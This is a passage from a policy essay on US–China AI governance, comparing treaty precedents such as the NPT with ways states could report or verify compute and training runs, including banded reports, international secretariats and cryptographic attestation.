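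The negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed a similar course. By the end of 1966, the US and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Those states wouldn't accept such an unequal treaty without something in return, so the negotiators added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. But Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that states receiving such help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

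That risk may be greater for AI, because older methods for making useful products could speed up a secret project. The model also measures the gap in discoveries, which nobody knows how to convert into months, so it can't be used to tell whether the US and China are in the right range. The bargain removes the leader's reason to refuse, but the follower would have to let its rival win, and China seems unlikely to agree to that. A smaller trade might have a better chance, with the leader sharing safety methods and the follower providing regular reports instead of promising to stop.

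### Agreements that need fewer disclosures

Another way to win acceptance is to choose an agreement that requires less openness. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare forms of technology governance by who enforces them and at what stage. They find no clear example of great powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a substitute. The great powers banned biological weapons, but they had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the treaty had no verification provisions. The missile treaty also fits this pattern, since both sides kept other nuclear missiles.

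The approach with the strongest precedent is called NPT+, in which a few powers keep the technology, agree on norms for its use, prevent its spread and share some of the benefits. Following chips across borders is less intrusive than watching what a rival does with them at home. The powers might need to disclose only modest things to one another, such as their military doctrines. An international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI, would also need less invasive monitoring than limits on every country would, though states would give up some sovereignty.

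Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager discuss limits, so their finding is less discouraging for a rule that only requires reports. It also suggests that the US and China could begin by reporting chip exports, since both have an interest in keeping large clusters away from terrorists and hostile states. Each would learn little about the other's training runs that way, so it would have little warning of a sudden advance.

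### Comparing report formats

The form of the report also affects how much a state has to reveal. Entries in this table without a cited source are judgements based on the race models and the research on verification.

| Format | What it shows about safety | What it reveals about capability | How fast a rival can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | Little, unless they include the split between uses | The most, and to everyone | At the next publication, though companies can also respond by racing |
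| Exchange between governments | The same as public figures, perhaps with more detail | As much, but to fewer readers | Within weeks if reports are frequent |
| International body bound to secrecy | Potentially a lot to the body, only a verdict to the rival | Little, if nobody leaks | After the body has investigated and told members |
| Broad bands | Almost nothing | A rough level, and large gaps | Slowly, because growth within a band is invisible |
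| Yes or no about a threshold | Only whether a large run is planned or under way | Very little, if the threshold is fixed | Early if due before a run, too late if due once a year |
| Shares without totals | How much weight safety gets, if the labels are honest | Little, unless outsiders can estimate the total | Quickly to a change in priorities, not to new chips |
| Cryptographic attestation | Only the agreed claim | Little each time, but patterns may leak (Daley) | Potentially within days, for declared chips only |

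Attestation is a way of proving a claim, so states could combine it with any of the other formats. A signed yes-or-no statement would reveal no more than an unsigned one, but the rival would have more reason to believe it. A mathematical proof can limit what a single exchange reveals but, as Daley notes, it doesn't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge unclear evidence.

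States would probably accept reporting their compute in bands more readily than reporting exact totals, but banded reports are slow to show growth. If each band covers a factor of ten and compute doubles every six months, a state at the bottom of a band can grow for about 20 months before its report changes. When the report does change, the rival learns the state's total almost exactly, because the state must have just crossed the boundary. Bands reveal large gaps, which often make a race less intense, and obscure small ones, but two states in the same band still learn that they may be close.

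An international body could see much more than rival governments would show each other. The IAEA's model agreement requires the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The draft by Scher and colleagues would instead have the technical body pass everything it learned to the US and China, which would help each check the other but remove most of the protection for secrets.

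A promise of secrecy also has to be believable. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam Hussein obstructed visits to his palaces and security offices, and American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons, although he had suspended the weapons programmes by 1996. Given this history, the US and China would each want their own people inside any secretariat, and would each worry about the other's people.

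States might also keep full records and open a small part only when their rival has a specific suspicion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes hashes that would keep an operator from rewriting its records afterwards. The rival would learn almost nothing in normal times, so a nervous leader might accept this arrangement. But an accused state could delay opening its records, and Daley warns that finding a banned run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". So the two governments would have to agree on deadlines for opening records before either had a reason to stall.
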